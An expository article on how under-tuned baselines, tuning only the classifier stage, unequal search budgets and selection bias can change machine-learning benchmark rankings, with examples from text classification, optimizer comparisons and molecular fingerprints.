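# Under-tuned baselines and machine-learning benchmark rankings

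## What a benchmark comparison tunes and what it leaves at default

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared test for comparing methods that learn from data. It has one or more datasets with known answers, a rule for splitting each dataset, and a metric that turns predictions into a score. Researchers train every method on one part of the data, test it on another part, and rank the methods by score. The ranking matters more than the scores. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accuracies shift from one dataset to the next even when the datasets are similar, while the ranking of well-known image models has stayed much the same. Rankings are less stable for language models scored on many tasks at once. Rank also determines which new methods count as progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025)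 describes a field in which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result.

A benchmark score belongs to a method with particular settings. If researchers tune one method carefully and run its rival on the software's default settings, the ranking reflects the difference in tuning as well as the methods. Many comparisons have a less visible version of this problem, in which researchers tune the last step of a method, the classifier, but leave the earlier step that turns raw data into numbers at its defaults.

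Take the Stanford sentiment treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews that a method must label positive or negative. Yogatama and Smith (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization of Text Representations*, used 6,920 of its sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. A method learns from the training sentences. The development sentences (more often called the validation set) serve for choosing among settings, and the test sentences come out once, at the end. The metric here is accuracy, the share of test sentences that get the right label. Other benchmarks use AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yogatama and Smith collected these results from earlier papers:

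| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Paragraph vector | 87.8 |
| Recursive neural tensor network | 85.4 |
| Matrix-vector recursive neural network | 82.9 |
| Recursive neural network | 82.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 81.8 |
| Average of word vectors | 80.1 |
| Linear support vector machine | 79.4 |

Naive Bayes and the support vector machine are baselines, the established or simple methods against which researchers compare a new one. The plain recursive neural network beats naive Bayes by 0.6 points, or about eleven sentences out of 1,821. The support vector machine comes last. The original authors reported that it used single words only, and did not specify how they weighted the word counts. Readers of the table therefore cannot tell whether it came last because of the method itself or because of its settings.

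Researchers choose configurations on a validation set to keep selection bias out of the test score. Anyone who tries many configurations and reports the best one, using the same score that picked it, will overestimate how good it is. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports significant selection bias on every benchmark examined, although rankings rarely changed when all the compared methods had the same advantage. When data are scarce, researchers often replace the single validation set with cross-validation. They split the training data into, for example, five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and rotate. Nested cross-validation adds outer splits used only to measure performance.

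### The two stages of a text classifier

A classifier such as logistic regression needs a fixed-length list of numbers as input. Feature extraction converts text into this list, which is called the representation. The downstream classifier then learns to predict the label from the representation. Feature extraction and the classifier together form a pipeline. In Yogatama and Smith's notation, a function x maps each document to a vector of N numbers, a learner L fits a classifier to those vectors and their labels, and the finished method is the composition of the two.

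scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used Python library, shows the first stage on four short sentences. They contain nine different words, so each sentence becomes a row of nine counts. "This is the second second document" gets a 2 in the column for "second", a 1 for each of its other words and 0 elsewhere. Word order disappears. "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" turn into identical rows, and no classifier, however well tuned, can tell them apart afterwards. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words brings the difference back, because only the question contains "is this". The price is a table of 21 columns instead of nine. A run of n neighbouring words is an n-gram, and the permitted lengths are a setting of the feature stage.

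A second setting is the weighting scheme. The vector can hold raw counts, or just ones and zeros for presence and absence, or tf-idf weights, which multiply each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. With scikit-learn's default options the factor is

idf(t) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1,

where n is the number of documents and df(t) the number that contain the term t. In the four-sentence example, "the" occurs in every sentence and gets a factor of 1. "Second" occurs in one and gets ln(5/2) + 1, about 1.92. The software then scales each row to length 1.

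Stop words such as "and" or "the" can carry information, for instance when the task is to recognise a writer's style, but analysts often drop them on the assumption that they don't.

Logistic regression is the second stage. It learns one weight for each column, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. With thousands of columns and only a few thousand documents it could fit the training data by giving large weights to accidental words, so training also penalises large weights. For labels y of +1 or −1, and leaving out the constant term, it minimises

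½‖w‖² + C · Σ ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)),

with the sum running over the training documents. The number C sets the balance. A small C means a strong penalty, that is, strong regularization.

Training finds the weights w, while hyperparameters such as C, the n-gram lengths and the weighting scheme are chosen before training. A default is the value that a software package or a convention supplies if the user doesn't choose one. The defaults below come from scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer* and *LogisticRegression* pages, and the last column lists the options that Yogatama and Smith gave to their search.

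| Stage | Hyperparameter | Default | Options searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | n-gram lengths | single words | any range from 1 to 3 |
| Features | weighting | tf-idf | counts, tf-idf, binary |
| Features | stop words | kept | kept or removed |
| Classifier | type of penalty | squared weights (L2) | L2 or absolute weights (L1) |
| Classifier | regularization strength | C = 1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ |

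With six n-gram ranges, three weightings and two ways of treating stop words, the three feature settings alone allow 36 representations. Yogatama and Smith note that the model's designer typically fixes the representation, perhaps after some experimentation, and that learning then focuses on the weights.

Recent papers still work this way. *Evaluating Modeling Approaches for Experience-Level Classification in Job Description* (2026) includes a classifier that sorts job advertisements by the experience they require. Its feature settings are chosen by hand: single words and pairs, at most 5,000 features, no stop words, and no terms that occur in fewer than five documents or in more than 80% of them. The search covers only C, with five values from 0.01 to 100, and 10 did best on the development set. The baseline in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language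 Models* (2026) rates software vulnerabilities from short descriptions. It uses at most 50,000 features and keeps stop words, because "not" and "without" can change what a vulnerability is. Its search also covers only C, with four values. The two papers treat stop words in opposite ways, and neither reports a search that tests the choice.

Classifier-only tuning searches over the classifier's settings while leaving feature extraction at its defaults. In the text examples, these fixed values often come from habit or a designer's judgement rather than from the software. Convention can even differ from the software's default. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) treats the removal of stop words in legal text analysis as a default that researchers inherit, whereas scikit-learn keeps them unless the user specifies otherwise. A value chosen by hand may well be good, but the search gives no evidence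 either way because it never varies that value.

Joint tuning searches over feature-extraction and classifier settings together. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) uses 40 random draws for each classifier, varying the lengths of character and word n-grams and the minimum document frequency alongside the regularization settings. It scores each draw by five-fold cross-validation on a fifth of the training data.

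### Three ways to shortchange a baseline

Complaints about weak baselines tend to run together three different faults, which have different remedies.

A baseline can run entirely at its defaults. The vulnerability study tunes its logistic regression but also reports a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) that it labels untuned, with a fixed 100 or 300 trees. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) leaves both the features and the classifiers at library defaults, on the grounds that this is reproducible and represents common practice. That argument is fair for a study of what practitioners do, but weaker for one that aims to find the best method. The gain in reproducibility is also limited, because R, Weka and scikit-learn often ship very different defaults for the same classifier, as *An empirical assessment of best-answer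 prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019) points out.

A baseline may also be tuned, but with a smaller search than its rival gets. The tuning budget is the number of configurations, or the amount of compute, that a method may use in its search. The number of configurations is only a rough guide to whether budgets are fair. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) searches 13 values of C for logistic regression and a grid of 48 combinations for a tree-based classifier on another representation. But the 13 values cover a single hyperparameter quite densely, while the 48 combinations are spread over four. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard for fairness as a comparable opportunity to perform well, which need not mean the same settings for every algorithm.

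The remaining fault is tuning only one stage of the pipeline, as in the job-advertisement baseline. Equal tuning budgets do not fix this, because a researcher could try a thousand values of the regularisation parameter C and the vectorizer would still discard everything beyond its 5,000 features.

A baseline can have any of these faults without being under-tuned. It is under-tuned if it ran with settings clearly worse than those a search as large as the competing methods received would have found. Sometimes the default is already close to the best value, so a search improves the score little or not at all. A method's tunability is how much its score improves with tuning instead of defaults, and it has to be measured. In the legal study, a search over six values of C found that 100 scored best, but the researchers chose 10 because it scored only about 0.001 and 0.003 lower on the two tasks,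 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of C hardly mattered, at least among the best-scoring values.

An under-tuned baseline can exaggerate how much a new model adds. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of a safety filter for Polish text, tf-idf with logistic regression scores 0.868 on the validation data, against 0.911 for a fine-tuned neural language model. On text from a different source, the scores are 0.462 and 0.496. The study cites these gaps of 4.3 and 3.4 points as a reason to temper claims for the neural model. If better n-gram settings raised the baseline by two points on both datasets, roughly half of the neural model's advantage would disappear. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) says a baseline should ideally get the same tuning attention as the researchers' own method.

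### Why researchers tune only the classifier

Part of the explanation is computing time. Once the features are stored, each new value of C requires only another round of training. Trying 13 values of C on one text representation means 13 configurations and one feature extraction, while trying them on all 36 means 468 configurations and 36 extractions. Software used to add to the computing time. In 2016 a scikit-learn user with an "expensive transformer" wrote to the project's mailing list that the grid search seemed to rerun the feature step for every classifier setting, and asked how to avoid it. Mueller (2016), in *How to not recalculate transformer in a Pipeline*, replied that the library had no solution yet. Scikit-learn's *Selecting dimensionality reduction with Pipeline and GridSearchCV* now demonstrates a cache that stores the result of the feature step at the first value of C and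 reloads it for the others. The cache saves no time when the feature settings change, so there is still an incentive to hold them fixed.

Computing time is a good reason to leave a feature extractor untuned when it is a large neural network that has to process every image, but a poor one when it only counts words. scikit-learn's *Sample pipeline for text feature extraction and evaluation* tunes both the feature extractor and the classifier in a small text pipeline. It tries 40 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation on 857 documents, and all 200 fits take 28 seconds.

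Convenience probably matters more in such cases. Scikit-learn has a version of logistic regression with built-in cross-validation. The library's manual describes the defaults of its word counter as "quite reasonable", and its page *Tuning the hyper-parameters of an estimator* notes that often a few hyperparameters have a large effect while the others can stay at default. Both pages also explain how to search the whole pipeline, so the software does not prevent researchers from doing this for text. It may have been an obstacle for molecules. Adamczyk and Ludynia (2024) observe in *Scikit-fingerprints* that most papers in that field tune only the classifier, and they suspect the reason is a lack of easy and efficient software.

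*ALHD* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written Arabic, gives five classical classifiers the same tf-idf features and the same data splits "to ensure fairness in comparison". This is fair for testing which classifier does best on those particular features. But the benchmark also compares the classical methods with neural language models, which adjust their own representation of the text during training, so the fixed features restrict only the classical methods.

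Many researchers who compare representations simplify the classifier on purpose. *AEF-Econ* (2026) follows the principle that the simplest possible classifier should reveal the quality of an embedding (a ready-made vector from a trained network). *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) passes every frozen embedding through the same logistic regression and searches four values of C. In *Distributed and parallel time series feature extraction for industrial big data applications*, Christ, Kempa-Liehr and Feindt (2016) left five classifiers at their defaults to get an "unbiased view" of the features. But defaults may suit some sets of features better than others, so using them does not guarantee a neutral comparison.

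A tuning choice can help some methods more than others without changing which one ranks first. *OlmoEarth v1.3* (2026) compares embeddings of satellite images from three sources, using classifiers with as few hyperparameters as possible so that no embedding suffers from a bad setting. Adding regularization to the linear classifiers helped two of the three sources but not the other. Even so, the larger OlmoEarth embedding stayed first on seven of eight datasets under every linear classifier, and on six of eight under random forests and a small neural network. It is still an open question when tuning one method less than another, or tuning only half of its pipeline, does change which method ranks first.

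## Why unequal tuning can reverse a ranking

A published score is usually the best of several attempts, since the researcher keeps whichever configuration does best on the validation set. More attempts raise the best score on average, and they raise it more for a method whose scores vary more between configurations. So two methods can change places in a ranking when the number of configurations tried for each changes, even if the methods stay the same.

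### The best of n trials

Write F(v) for the probability that one random configuration scores at most v. The best of n configurations scores at most v only if all n of them do. The draws are independent, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ,

and the expected best score is the average of v under this new distribution:

E[best of n] = ∫ v d(F(v)ⁿ).

If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral simplifies to μ + σ·eₙ, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) gives eₙ as 1.163 for five draws and 1.539 for ten. It is zero for one draw and about 2.04 for 30.

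Suppose method A scores 80 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and method B scores 79 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Trials for each method | eₙ | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.00 | 79.00 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 80.85 | 80.69 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 81.03 | 81.06 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 81.54 | 82.08 |
| 30 | 2.043 | 82.04 | 83.09 |

B overtakes A when its larger spread makes up for its lower mean, which requires (2 − 1)·eₙ to exceed 80 − 79. This first happens at four trials. Which method is better therefore depends on how many trials the user can run, even when both methods get the same number.

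Unequal budgets distort the comparison much more. If A gets thirty tuning trials and B gets one, A leads by three points, 82.0 to 79.0. If B gets thirty and A gets one, B leads by 3.1 points. A researcher could therefore shift the gap by about six points just by choosing which method to tune.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found a crossing of this kind in real data. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a sentence, on a version of the Stanford sentiment treebank with five grades instead of two. With fewer than ten trials each, logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy. With more trials the network moved ahead, and its best configuration reached 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. The logistic regression search covered n-gram lengths, weighting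 and stop words, so it tuned both stages of this baseline. But counting the budget in trials favours the network, because one of its trials took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while one of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Dodge and colleagues also found that the order of three text representations depended on the budget, this time measured in hours. Below two hours, simple pretrained word vectors did best. Between about six hours and a day, the fixed output of a pretrained language model called ELMo was ahead. With ten days, letting ELMo's weights adjust to the task worked better. An earlier study had recommended keeping ELMo fixed, which was right for a budget of about a day.

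An unequal comparison can still support a conclusion if the method with fewer trials wins. Dodge and colleagues note that giving the winner a bigger budget would not change that conclusion. When the method with more trials wins, its lead could come from the method, the extra trials, or both.

### Estimating the curve from a single search

Nobody has to repeat a search many times to draw such a curve. A researcher who has run m random trials sorts the scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to vₘ, and estimates F(vᵢ) as i/m. The formula for the expected maximum then becomes a weighted average:

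Estimated best of n = Σ vᵢ · [(i/m)ⁿ − ((i−1)/m)ⁿ].

For example, five trials might score 70, 74, 76, 77 and 78. For n = 1, every score has weight 1/5 and the estimate is the mean, 75. For n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 76.5. The formula needs the score of every trial, so a log of the best score so far is not enough, as *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) makes clear in its derivation.

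This estimate is slightly too low on average because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice, and a repeated trial can't improve on itself. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved the bias and proposed averaging over all sets of n different trials instead, which gives 76.9 in the example. They also found a case where the bias changed the ranking. On a news classification task, an LSTM (a network that reads text in order) is harder to tune than a plain feed-forward network but better after enough trials. With 25 trials of each, the original estimator on average still put the feed-forward network ahead for budgets of 20 to 25, where the LSTM was better.

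Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who proposed the original formula, replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that the formula is biased but still recommended it, showing that the unbiased estimate varies more from one search to the next. In their simulation, the original was closer to the true value on average. When they compared two real text classifiers with 15 to 30 trials each, the unbiased version picked the worse one more often.

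The choice of estimator matters less than the number of trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from the news classification results. The LSTM beat the feed-forward network at some budget in only one of the samples, and switching estimators made little difference by comparison. Resampling the trials to get a confidence interval, the usual way to handle such uncertainty, works badly here because a sample rarely contains the best score the method could reach. Tang and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20. Lourie and colleagues instead put a confidence band around F and raise its limits to the nth power, which gives a valid band for the whole curve. When they compared the language model DeBERTaV3 with its predecessor, DeBERTa, 48 trials of each were enough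 to separate the two bands at every budget.

### When feature settings and classifier settings interact

More trials do not help if the search never reaches the right settings. Let S(φ, λ) be the score of a pipeline with feature settings φ and classifier settings λ, and let φ₀ be the default features. Then

max over λ of S(φ₀, λ) ≤ max over φ and λ of S(φ, λ).

The left side is the most that classifier-only tuning can achieve. It can't exceed the right side, because the joint search includes every pipeline with default features. The two sides are equal only if some best pipeline uses the default features.

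How much a researcher loses depends partly on whether the stages interact. Here is an invented example with two options for each:

| | Weak regularization (default) | Strong regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Default features | 78 | 80 |
| Alternative features | 76 | 84 |

A researcher who tunes only the classifier stays in the top row and ends at 80. A careful researcher might also check the alternative features, but with the default classifier they score 76 instead of 78, so the change looks harmful and the researcher drops it. Yet the best pipeline, in the bottom right cell, uses those features with the tuned classifier and scores 84. If the effects of the two changes added up, it would score 78, because the features lower the score by two points and the tuning raises it by two, so the extra six points come from combining them.

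Something similar could easily happen with text. Adding word pairs might lower the score under a weak penalty, which lets the classifier fit accidental pairs, but raise the score under a strong penalty.

In this example, tuning one stage after the other works only if regularization comes first. Tuning regularization raises the score from 78 to 80, and testing the alternative features then raises it to 84. A researcher who starts with the features keeps the default ones, and tuning regularization then raises the score only to 80. The order of tuning therefore determines whether the pipeline ranks above or below a rival method that scores 82.

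### How much tuning gains in practice

Whether such losses are common is an empirical matter, and there are two ways to measure them. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, start from the defaults. Let R(θ) be the expected loss of an algorithm with configuration θ on a given dataset, θ₀ the default configuration and θ* the best one for that dataset. The algorithm's tunability on the dataset is

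d = R(θ₀) − R(θ*).

The tunability of a single hyperparameter is the gain from tuning it while all the others stay at their defaults. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) instead measures tuning risk, which is the loss from fixing one hyperparameter at its default while tuning all the others, compared with tuning everything. In the two-by-two example, the features have zero tunability because changing them alone never helps, but their tuning risk is four points, the difference between 84 and 80. Tuning risk is the more relevant measure for a benchmark that tunes the classifier and leaves the features at their default.

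Probst and colleagues tested six algorithms on 38 two-class datasets from OpenML, a public collection. For each of five of the algorithms, they analysed 500,000 random configurations, spread over the datasets and scored by ten-fold cross-validation. On every dataset, they trained a model to predict the score from the settings and searched its predictions for the best configuration. They measured how much this configuration improved on the software's defaults and on "optimal defaults", the single configuration with the lowest average loss over all the datasets. The table gives mean gains in AUROC, with standard errors from the journal version by Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl.

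| Algorithm | Gain over software defaults | Gain over optimal defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (linear model with L1 and L2 penalties) | 0.069 ± 0.019 | 0.024 ± 0.013 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 ± 0.011 | 0.042 ± 0.007 |
| Gradient boosting (trees added one after another) | 0.043 ± 0.006 | 0.014 ± 0.006 |
| Single decision tree | 0.038 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.031 ± 0.006 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
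| Random forest | 0.010 ± 0.003 | 0.006 ± 0.001 |

Leaving every algorithm at its defaults therefore favors some algorithms over others. On average, it lowers the elastic net's performance by 0.059 more than the random forest's, which is enough to change their order in many comparisons. Much of this difference comes from the software rather than the algorithm. The elastic net package sets the penalty to zero by default, and a better default shared across datasets removes about two thirds of the gain from tuning. Probst and colleagues chose the optimal defaults on the same datasets they used to evaluate them, so these defaults look a little too good. With defaults chosen on other datasets, the elastic net's remaining gain from tuning is 0.037 instead of 0.024.

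The averages also include a few extreme cases. Tuning the elastic net gained a mean of 0.024 over the optimal defaults, but more than half of that came from one dataset, where the gain was about 0.5.

A researcher who tunes only a baseline's regularization strength can miss most of the available gain, even after trying many values. In the results for single hyperparameters, tuning C, which controls the support vector machine's regularization strength, gained 0.016 over the software defaults, out of a possible 0.056. Tuning only the kernel, which measures how similar two examples are, gained 0.030, as did tuning only gamma, which sets how fast that similarity falls with distance.

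Probst and colleagues also measured interactions between settings. In the decision tree, one pair interacted strongly: the size of the smallest group of examples that the tree may split, and the size of the smallest group that may remain at the end of a branch. Tuning each alone gained 0.004 and 0.006 respectively over the optimal defaults, and tuning both gained 0.011. The tree's other pairs interacted weakly, with tuning both settings adding less than 0.002 beyond tuning the better one alone. These measurements cover only classifier settings on ready-made tables, so they don't show how strongly features and classifier interact.

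Weerts and colleagues tested only support vector machines and random forests, but ran the full searches instead of predicting their results. They used 59 OpenML datasets, 100 random trials per search and nested cross-validation, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. For each dataset, they took the ten best of 1,000 random configurations on each of the other datasets and set each default to the most common value among them. For two settings, they also tested scikit-learn's own default.

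Fixing gamma at the study's computed default lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average, compared with 0.4 points under scikit-learn's rule of the time, one divided by the number of features. A default that adapts to the data can be much safer than a constant. In seven of eleven tests, fixing a setting was non-inferior to tuning it, meaning that the typical error rate rose by less than 1% of its value. Five of those seven were random forest settings. The four that failed were C, gamma under both defaults, and one version of a random forest setting.

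Leaving a setting at its default sometimes even beats tuning it. When Weerts and colleagues fixed the random forest's minimum leaf size, accuracy was 0.3 points higher on average than when they tuned it along with everything else. This is consistent with the inequality above, which is about the best configuration that exists. A search of 100 trials may not find that configuration, and fixing a setting at a good value leaves more trials for the rest. Joint tuning can lose to classifier-only tuning in the same way if the search budget is small and the default features are good. Lourie and colleagues saw a hint of this effect with DeBERTaV3, where fixing the number of training passes at three did slightly better, for the same compute, than searching between one and four.

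The largest of these studies, Sipper's *High Per Parameter* (2022), found that tuning typically gained little. It compared tuned and default versions of 26 algorithms on 250 datasets, in almost 29 million runs. Each tuned version got 50 trials of a search that uses earlier results to choose the next configuration. The median improvement in accuracy was zero for eight of the 13 classifiers, including logistic regression, and no more than 1.9% for any of them. Some methods that predict a number instead of a class gained far more, with a median improvement of about 70% for kernel ridge regression. The gains also depended on the metric. Tuning naive Bayes had a median effect of zero on accuracy but raised its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 10.5%.

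Sipper's summary score ranks the random forest as the classifier with the most to gain from tuning, while Probst and colleagues found it had the least. *To tune or not to tune?* (2021) supports Probst and colleagues' finding. Across 200 datasets, random forests and single decision trees were the least tunable, and support vector machines were among the most. The conflict comes mostly from different ways of averaging the results. Sipper's score combines medians with means and standard deviations. The random forest's median improvement was zero, but its mean was 154% because the default settings did very badly on a few datasets. A rare bad default is still a serious risk for a benchmark with one or two datasets, because there may be no others to reveal the problem.

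### How a larger search can pick a worse configuration

The validation score, treated as exact up to this point, is a noisy measurement, so the configuration with the highest score probably benefited from luck as well as good settings.

If 30 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, their scores on a validation set of 64 examples will each have a standard deviation of about five points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 30 would score around 2.04 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or about 90%. On 256 examples the standard deviation is half as large, and the best score would be about 85%. Real configurations share the same validation examples, so their errors overlap and the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of trials and shrinks with the size of the validation set. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that no statistical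 correction is perfect, because no unbiased estimator exists for the best true score among several candidates with noisy measurements.

A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen configuration, but it can't correct a bad choice. Bajgar and colleagues show that if validation and test scores have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, choosing the best of n configurations by validation score raises the expected test score by ρ·σ·eₙ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the test scores. In the example of methods A and B, a correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit of every extra trial, so B needs 28 trials instead of four to overtake A. In some of their experiments with neural networks, Bajgar and colleagues found a correlation close to zero. A longer search then raises the validation score but has little or no effect on the test score.

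Test performance can even get worse as the search goes on. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) reports an experiment in which a classifier was tuned by four-fold cross-validation on each of 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps of the search and then slowly rose, while the cross-validation error kept falling, because the search had begun to fit chance features of the sample.

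They then tested it on 13 standard datasets with two versions of the same classifier. The simple version has one setting for the width of its kernel, and the flexible version has a separate width for every input column. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one by setting all the widths equal, so its best possible error can't be higher. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one. On the heart disease data, with 170 training examples, the simple version had an error rate of 16.7% and the flexible version 22.8%, although the flexible version had scored better on the tuning criterion. Joint tuning also adds settings, so it carries the same risk on small datasets. This is a reason to keep the feature search short when there are few examples, and to check the result on data not used in the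 search.

Giving every method the same biased procedure does not make the comparison fair. Cawley and Talbot found that reporting scores on data already used to choose hyperparameters favours the methods that over-fit that data most during tuning. Their datasets are small, with 140 to 1,300 training examples, which probably makes the effect stronger than on large benchmarks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, in contrast, found that rankings rarely changed when all methods were tuned on the test set. A single split can mislead even when the test is unbiased. Cawley and Talbot compared two classifiers on 100 random splits of one dataset, and the one with the lower average error won on 64 and lost on 36.

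### How the search space can support opposite conclusions

The distribution F at the start of this section depends on both the method and the ranges from which the researcher draws configurations.

Ranges that are too wide waste trials. If half of the range for method A is useless, only about 15 of 30 trials are useful, and the expected best score falls from 82.0 to about 81.7. The loss is small at this budget, but with three trials there is a one in eight chance that all of them land in the useless half. Ranges that are too narrow can cause a loss that more trials won't fix, because the search never tries configurations outside them.

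Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee a fair comparison. Dodge and colleagues note that researchers know better hyperparameter ranges for popular models, because other people have spent years narrowing them down. A new method may have to start with wide ranges. An old baseline's usual ranges can be too narrow if they come from other data.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that tuning one extra setting can overturn a well-known result about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all the weights, while Adam adapts the step for each weight. An influential earlier study trained an image classifier with both and concluded that SGD and similar methods give better test accuracy. Cooper and colleagues got the same result when they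 repeated the experiment with the same search, which tuned the step size but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's formula, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

Adam's update formula suggests why. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, plus ε. If ε is large compared with that measure, Adam divides all the steps by nearly the same number and behaves much like SGD with momentum. A search that includes large values of ε, and step sizes to match, can therefore find settings where Adam does about as well as SGD with momentum. If ε stays at its tiny default, the search can't reach those settings.

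Significance tests did not reveal the problem. The error bars in the first experiment were small enough to support the conclusion that SGD was better, but they measured variation between repeated runs within one search space and could not show what would happen in another. Similarly, a researcher who leaves the features at their defaults and repeats the classifier search with 100 random seeds will get a very precise estimate of the classifier's performance on those features.

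Cooper and colleagues describe the danger with a thought experiment borrowed from Descartes. A demon with a fixed amount of computing time runs any searches it likes, deletes any results it likes, and shows the researcher the rest. If the demon could produce evidence both that one algorithm is better and that it is not, the procedure for drawing conclusions is open to deception. An arbitrary choice of search space can have the same effect without any cheating. Cooper and colleagues developed a version of random search and proved that, within a limit on computing time, it never leads to contradictory conclusions. The proof covers only the search spaces that the researcher allows. If none of them includes the feature settings, the conclusions will be consistent with each other but may still be wrong about the pipelines.

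## Experiments on molecular fingerprints

Chemists predict molecular properties with the same two-stage pipeline used in text classification. A molecular fingerprint turns a molecule's graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, into a vector for the classifier. Fingerprints are the standard baselines for neural networks in drug discovery. They have only a few settings, so it is fairly easy to measure how much the default settings reduce performance.

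### How an extended-connectivity fingerprint works

The extended-connectivity fingerprint (ECFP) is probably the most popular molecular fingerprint. It lists the small pieces that make up a molecule, much as a word counter lists the words in a document.

The ECFP algorithm first gives each atom except hydrogen an integer identifier, computed from the atom's element, the number of its non-hydrogen neighbours and a few other simple properties. A carbon at the end of a chain therefore has a different identifier from a carbon in the middle. The algorithm then works in rounds, each time combining every atom's identifier with those of its neighbours to make a new one. After one round, an atom's identifier covers everything within one bond of it, and after two rounds, everything within two bonds. The number of rounds is the radius. The fingerprint keeps the identifiers from every round, so a larger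 radius adds bigger pieces without removing the small ones. Adamczyk, Ludynia and Czech (2025), in *Molecular Fingerprints Are Strong Models for Peptide Function Prediction*, compare an ECFP of radius 2 to a two-layer graph neural network with no weights to learn.

The number of possible pieces is enormous, so the software maps the identifiers to a vector of fixed length. It usually divides each identifier by the length and uses the remainder as the column number, a step known as hashing. With 2,048 columns, the identifiers 5,000 and 7,048 both leave a remainder of 904, so they share a column. This is called a collision, and the classifier can no longer tell the two pieces apart. With 4,096 columns, they would go to columns 904 and 2,952.

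Finally, each column holds either a bit, which records whether the piece occurs, or a count of how often it occurs. Octane and decane are straight chains of eight and ten carbons. With radius 2 and bits, their fingerprints are identical, because decane only repeats pieces that octane already has. Counts distinguish them, and so does a radius of 3, because decane has a carbon at least four bonds from both ends and octane doesn't. One setting can therefore partly make up for another.

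| Setting | Usual default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 2 (the name ECFP4 refers to the diameter) | A larger radius adds bigger pieces, which also need columns |
| Length | 2,048 columns, sometimes 1,024 | A longer vector has fewer collisions but takes more memory |
| Values | Bits | Counts also record repetition and, indirectly, size |
| Assigning columns | Hashing | Other methods can give common pieces a column of their own |

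Other fingerprints record different pieces of a molecule. Topological Torsion uses paths of four atoms, the RDKit fingerprint uses all connected pieces of up to seven bonds, and the Ghose-Crippen fingerprint uses a list of patterns that chemists chose in advance.

### Tuning the fingerprint and fixing the classifier

Adamczyk and Ludynia observed that most papers in the field tune only the classifier. They instead kept a random forest at its default settings and tuned every fingerprint in their library that works from the flat molecular graph, except one that was too slow. The three datasets come from MoleculeNet, a widely used collection. BACE is about blocking an enzyme, BBBP about crossing the blood-brain barrier, and HIV about stopping the virus from replicating. A scaffold split put molecules with different core structures into the training and test sets, which makes the test harder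 and more like predicting the behaviour of new kinds of molecules.

The paper gives results for the five fingerprints that gained most from tuning. The table gives AUROC in percent. The first number in each pair is the default score, calculated as the tuned score minus the reported gain.

| Fingerprint | BACE | BBBP | HIV | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghose-Crippen | 81.1 → 84.0 | 68.4 → 73.3 | 71.7 → 76.0 | 4.0 |
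| RDKit | 81.8 → 83.0 | 67.2 → 73.0 | 76.1 → 76.7 | 2.5 |
| Laggner | 77.0 → 80.1 | 73.1 → 73.8 | 75.1 → 76.1 | 1.6 |
| Avalon | 81.5 → 83.8 | 70.7 → 71.3 | 76.3 → 78.0 | 1.5 |
| EState | 80.6 → 82.3 | 70.7 → 71.7 | 76.4 → 76.4 | 0.9 |

The largest single gain was 5.8 points, for the RDKit fingerprint on BBBP. Switching Ghose-Crippen from bits to counts produced an average gain of 4.0 points.

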